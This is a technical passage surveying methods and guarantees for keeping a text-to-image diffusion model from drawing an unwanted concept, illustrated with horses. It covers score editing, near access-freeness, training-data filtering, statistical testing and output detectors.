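An edit to the score comes after all of the denoiser's nonlinear layers, so the denoiser cannot undo it within the same step. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, developed such a method. To replace a horse with a cow, it would do the following at every step:

1. Run the denoiser on the current latent with prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a horse" and "a cow", and subtract one score from the other. The difference gives the direction of the concept at this latent.
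2. Compute the scores for the original prompt, "a horse on a ranch", and for a prompt with the new concept, "a cow".
3. Keep the original score except along the concept direction, where the new prompt's score replaces it.

If Π is the projection onto the concept direction, the edited score is

s_edit = (I − Π) · s(original) + Π · s(new)

A concept with more possible values needs more directions, at most one fewer than the number of values.

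Wang and colleagues prove that causally separable concepts correspond to separate terms in the score. The animal and the setting are causally separable if one part of the picture depends only on the animal, another only on the setting, and the rest on neither. The probability of the picture is then a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the score, which is the gradient of that logarithm. If this holds at every noise level, step 3 replaces the horse's term in the score with the cow's. It can also change the setting if the animal and setting terms overlap in direction. Using "a cow on a ranch" as the new prompt would prevent this, but an owner who had that prompt could generate the picture directly from it.

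Causal separability often fails. Wang and colleagues give the example of species and sex. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of the picture shows sex independently of species. The method failed when they tested it on this pair. A prompt with a horse and rider probably presents the same difficulty, because the rider's posture depends on whether there is a horse to sit on.

Where the concepts are easier to separate, the method can control how often a concept appears. Stable Diffusion almost always drew a man for "a portrait of a mathematician". Replacing the score along the direction for sex with the score for "person" produced both men and women. In another test, ten raters compared pictures of 49 unusual combinations of subject and style, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting. They preferred Concept Algebra 48% of the time and ordinary prompting 16%. Neither test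 measured how often a removed object reappears. The method is also slow, since with a single concept direction it can require five runs of the denoiser per step, compared with two for ordinary guidance.

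## What can be guaranteed about the pictures themselves?

The owner can establish a limit on how often horses appear by comparing the whole generator with one whose training data contained no horses, or by checking the finished pictures for horses. Neither method requires examining the prompt embedding or the denoiser's predictions, and the limit holds however the network represents a horse.

### Near access-freeness

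Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed near access-freeness, or NAF, to keep generators from copying works in their training data. They compare the generator with a safe one, trained without the protected work. The generator is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, it gives each possible picture at most 2^k times the probability that the safe generator gives it. Adding up the probabilities of all pictures with a horse gives

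P(horse | prompt) ≤ 2^k · P_safe(horse | prompt)

If k is 3 and the safe generator draws a horse 0.01% of the time, the other generator draws one at most 0.08% of the time. Both generators receive the same prompt, so the owner doesn't need a reference prompt.

The limit is this tight because it applies to every picture separately. Vyas and colleagues also consider a version that limits only the KL divergence, which is an average over pictures. By the sharper inequality in the previous section, a KL divergence of 3 bits would allow a horse rate of up to 29%.

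*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) describes a simple way to obtain the stronger version. The method draws n outputs from the safe model and returns one of them, chosen by any rule. The rule can return an output only if it is among the n draws, so no output becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the safe model. An owner with a horse-free generator could draw eight pictures for each prompt and return the best, which gives k = log₂ 8 = 3. The paper is about text, but the proof works for pictures too. Every picture still comes from the safe generator, though, so choosing among eight doesn't help if that generator can't draw what the user wants.

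### Combining two generators

Training a separate safe generator for every protected work would be impractical. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train a generator on each half. If a work occurs in only one half, the generator trained on the other half is safe for that work. They then give each picture y the smaller of its two probabilities and rescale:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

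Here x is the prompt, and Z(x) is the overlap between the two distributions. The result is near access-free with k at most log₂(1/Z(x)).

For example, suppose that half of the time each generator returns a picture it has memorised, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution. Neither generator ever produces the other's memorised picture. Taking the minimum removes both memorised pictures and keeps the shared half, so Z is ½ and k is at most 1.

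The probability of a finished picture is hard to compute for diffusion models because many denoising runs can lead to it. Vyas and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of complete runs. They drew runs from a generator trained on all the data and rejected any run that was more than 2^500 times as likely under that generator as under at least one of the two generators trained on half the data. The training set was CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, plus many copies of two other pictures. The copies made up about 2% of the total. The rule rejected 3.5% of the runs, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

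Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe generator would produce any particular picture of this size with a probability of about 2^−7,680, so even with a factor of 2^500, the limit on an exact copy is below 2^−7,000. They don't offer a similar estimate for near-copies.

### A horse is not a single work

The safe generator produces a broad concept much more often than an exact copy of a particular picture, so the bound restricts broad concepts far less. If it draws a horse in 0.01% of pictures, or about 2^−13.3, any k of 13.3 or more would allow a horse in every picture. Vijayavallabh proves more generally that a budget of k bits excludes no event whose probability under the safe model is 2^−k or higher. A factor of 2^500 can therefore give strong protection against exact copies while giving none against horses.

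Vyas and colleagues intend to protect single works, not artists' styles, because copyright doesn't cover styles. If a work occurs in m training items, they split the data into m + 1 parts, so that at least one part lacks it. A concept that occurs in ten million pictures would require more than ten million parts. The owner could instead put all the horse pictures in one half of the data, but would have to find every one of them. A generator trained on the other half would already be the horse-free generator the owner wants.

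Taking the minimum of the two could even make the combined generator draw horses again. Suppose that for "a horse on a ranch" the first generator always draws a horse, while the horse-free one does so 0.01% of the time. The minimum is then zero for every picture without a horse, so after rescaling, the combined generator always draws one. This is consistent with the theorem, because the overlap Z is at most 0.0001, so the limit on k is at least 13.3, which is too high to rule this out.

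### Objections and replies

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a single work can be reproduced in the same way. In the proof, each half-data generator stores its training works in a table, indexed by the ideas they contain. When a user enters the ideas of a stored work, one generator returns that work with certainty, and the other gives it a tiny probability. Rescaling the minimum of the two probabilities raises the work's probability to 1, so the user copies a protected work without entering any of its protected expression.

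This depends on k being large for some prompts, but Cohen also proved that a small fixed k isn't enough. Each answer can reveal a little about the training data, and a user who asks often enough can combine what the answers reveal. Similarly, if each picture has a 0.08% chance of containing a horse, someone who requests 1,000 pictures has a 55% chance of getting at least one horse.

Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. When prompted with the protected picture's original caption, the generator produced a copy 0.40% of the time in a single attempt, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. The attacked method differed somewhat from the one in the theorem, so Cohen treats the result as strong evidence of a weakness but not proof.

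*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that near access-freeness is too strict for copyright law, which permits parodies and other fair uses and lets anyone reuse ideas. The paper also argues that it is too lenient, because protected expression can enter the data through other works. For example, Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A generator trained on Warhol's portraits could reproduce elements of the photograph even if the photograph was never in the data.

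Cohen agrees with both points but replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. A condition can be sufficient to prevent infringement even if it is too strict, but not if it is too lenient. The same reply works for an owner who wants no horses at all, because there is no permitted use to protect. The leniency problem remains, since a "safe" generator might learn about horses from statues, carousels or the backgrounds of street scenes.

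Cohen proposes an alternative guarantee based on differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can affect the result. The guarantee requires each work's protected content to appear in at most one training item. Cohen considers this feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for the data needed to train a large generator from scratch. The guarantee would also offer little protection against a broad concept that appears in many pictures, because the limits for single items multiply. If leaving out one picture can change a probability by a factor of e (about 2.7), leaving out ten can change it by a factor of about 22,000.

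Critics also doubt that anyone can collect enough clean data to train a useful safe model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) addresses this doubt for text by using a small safe model trained only on openly licensed writing to constrain a much larger model trained on mixed data. When the large model's probabilities for the next word differ from the safe model's by more than the allowed amount, the method moves them towards the safe model's. This removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the two models while keeping the text nearly as fluent and accurate as the large model's.

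The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. The budget grows with every token, and at the published setting it reaches 600 nats for a 200-token response (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Vijayavallabh calculated that a typical protected 50-token passage has a probability of about e^−160 under the safe model. A 600-nat budget therefore places no limit on how likely the model is to reproduce such a passage, although the method does reduce copying in practice.

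*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) combines several models and assumes that a certain number of them are safe, without needing to know which. It sometimes produces no output, which would help with "a horse on a ranch", where a horse-free generator and an ordinary one share almost no likely pictures. But the method has to compute each model's probability for a candidate output, which Vyas and colleagues found difficult for diffusion models.

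### Removing horses from the training data

If the training data contain no horses, the generator can't reproduce a memorized picture of one. It also can't learn from pictures to connect the word "horse" with the animal's appearance. Removing horses from the training data is the most direct approach, but it depends on finding every horse.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding the pictures to remove. The best found 94% of them. If a training set included ten million pictures with horses, an equally good filter would leave 600,000 of them.

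Even a perfect filter on the training data wouldn't make it impossible for a generator to draw a horse, because generators can combine things they learned separately. One trained on donkeys, zebras and brown cows might respond to "a tall brown donkey with short ears and a long mane" with something most people would call a horse. The text encoder adds to the problem because developers usually reuse one from an earlier model without changing it. Even in a generator trained without horses, the embedding of "horse" may therefore be close to that of "donkey".

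Creţu and colleagues trained generators on filtered data and tested them with a harmless concept in place of the illegal one. These generators needed more attempts but still drew the concept. Fine-tuning could bring it back even after perfect filtering, so the protection doesn't last once other people have the weights. Filtering also made the generators worse at drawing related things, such as playgrounds. Removing every horse from the training data might similarly make a generator draw ranches less convincingly.

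A broader filter can work better. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier generator whose developers removed all pictures of people from the data and then could no longer get it to draw a person. For horses, the equivalent might be to remove all pictures of hoofed animals.

*Pristine Models* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by separating, during training, what a generator learns about unwanted concepts from the useful things it learns from the same pictures. It aims to match the safety of a generator trained only on safe data and the quality of one trained on everything. This doesn't guarantee a particular horse rate, so the owner would still have to measure it.

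### Counting horses in a sample

The owner can estimate an upper limit on how often the generator draws a horse by testing it, without a theory of how it works. Suppose the owner samples N prompts at random, generates one picture for each and finds no horse. If the true horse rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^N. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 pictures, the limit is about 0.1%.

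A guarantee based on test pictures applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose each test prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a rodeo, and that rodeo prompts always produce a horse while the others never do. Horses then appear in 0.1% of pictures on average, and a test of 3,000 pictures has a 5% chance of including none, but a user who asks for a rodeo gets a horse every time.

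Establishing a separate limit for each prompt requires many more pictures. For 1,000 prompts, a limit of 0.1% on each, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold, requires about 9,900 pictures per prompt, or 9.9 million in total. These limits don't cover the other prompts that users will write.

Even for a single prompt, confirming that at most one picture in a million contains a horse takes 3 million pictures without one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed for text. This method samples from a second model that produces the unwanted output more often, then weights each output by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The owner of an image generator that adds noise at every step could compute this ratio for a complete run, because each step samples from a Gaussian with a known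 centre. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very unreliable if the second model rarely produces the kinds of horse picture that the original model does.

### Testing prompts near the concept

Ordinary users may not write the prompts that an attacker would try. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show that an attack's success depends heavily on how long the attacker searches. They ran automated searches for prompts that would restore sexual content in SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, after each of three erasure methods. The searches never succeeded with 100 queries, but with 10,000 their success rates for the three methods were 8%, 60% and 65%, and still rising.

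Mansi and colleagues propose a statistical limit instead. They take the embeddings of prompts about the concept and move them by limited amounts along a direction that a linear classifier associates with it. One classifier checks whether the moved embedding still contains the concept, and another checks the resulting picture. The upper limit is the sum of

- the rate at which the first classifier no longer finds the concept in the embedding,
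- the rate at which the second classifier finds it in the picture,
- the error rates of both classifiers, and
- margins for sampling error.

The margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees a margin ε with error probability δ given ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples. For ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, that is about 12,270 pictures.

The other terms in the upper limit can be larger than the rate the classifier measures. The classifier found violence in 15.8% of the pictures from the unedited SDXL-Turbo, but the upper limit was 73.7% with 99% confidence. The limit would still have been 57.9% if the classifier had found no violence. This method therefore could not confirm a horse rate of 0.1% without far more accurate classifiers.

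For six erasure methods, the average limits ranged from 5.1% to 71.1%. The limit was higher than the success rate of every attack in 32 of 36 comparisons, but at least one attack exceeded it in the other four. Attacks can exceed the limit because it is an average over randomly moved embeddings, derived from 600 prompts per concept, and an attacker needs only one embedding that works. Mansi and colleagues describe the limit as holding uniformly over the whole neighbourhood, but an average can't establish that.

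An owner who uses LEACE would have to move the embeddings before the edit, because afterwards a logistic regression should no longer find a "horse" direction along which to move them.

### Checking every picture

The owner can also run a horse detector on each picture and release only those in which it finds no horse. If the edited generator draws a horse in 2% of its pictures and the detector misses 5% of those horses, then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of all pictures drawn are released with a horse. This figure applies whether the request used the word "horse", the phrase "a cowboy in the saddle" or an uploaded photograph, as long as both rates hold for such requests.

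The 5% has to be the detector's miss rate on horses drawn by this generator. A detector that finds 95% of horses in ordinary photographs may do worse on those that remain after erasure, such as a faint horse in the background or an animal that is half horse and half cow. If it misses half of these, the released share rises to 1%.

The owner can measure the detector's miss rate on the edited generator's own pictures. If the detector finds all of 59 randomly chosen horses, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. If 2% of the pictures contain a horse, getting 59 horses takes about 3,000 pictures, and people have to look through them to find the horses the detector missed.

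A stricter detector misses fewer horses but blocks more harmless pictures. In *InGuard* (2026), an automatic checker flagged between 0.03% and 3.20% of the pictures that five recent generators made from harmless prompts, depending on the generator and the type of content. Some of those pictures may really have contained something harmful, so these figures are not false-alarm rates, but they give an idea of how many harmless requests a checker might affect.

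*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that checks and corrects the picture during denoising. The method can guarantee that the result satisfies a condition if a smooth function describes that condition exactly. No such function is known for "contains a horse", and a trained classifier only approximates one. In the paper's experiments, classifiers sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe, so the method didn't correct them.

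### What each guarantee covers

The table compares these guarantees with those from earlier sections, for an owner who wants few or no horses.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Which prompts it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear guardedness | How much a linear predictor can gain from the embedding, under a convex loss. It doesn't limit the horse rate. | The fitting prompts, taken together | The class means are exactly equal, which for LEACE requires β = 1 |
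| Full independence | The difference between the horse rates for prompts with and without "horse", which must be zero. Both rates can be high. | Prompts from the distribution for which independence holds, on average | No predictor can detect the concept, and no information about it bypasses the edited embedding |
| Closeness to a reference prompt | The horse rate for an edited prompt, compared with its reference prompt | Each prompt whose predictions are close enough to the reference's | The reference rate is low, and the sampler adds noise at every step |
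| Near access-freeness | The probability of any kind of picture, as a multiple of the safe generator's | Every prompt for which k is small enough | The safe generator's training data lack the concept, and it rarely draws it anyway |
| Testing | The average horse rate, with a stated confidence | Prompts drawn like the test prompts | The samples are independent, and the count of horses is accurate |
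| Output checking | The share of pictures released with a horse | Prompts for which the measured drawing and miss rates hold | The detector's miss rate applies to this generator's horses |
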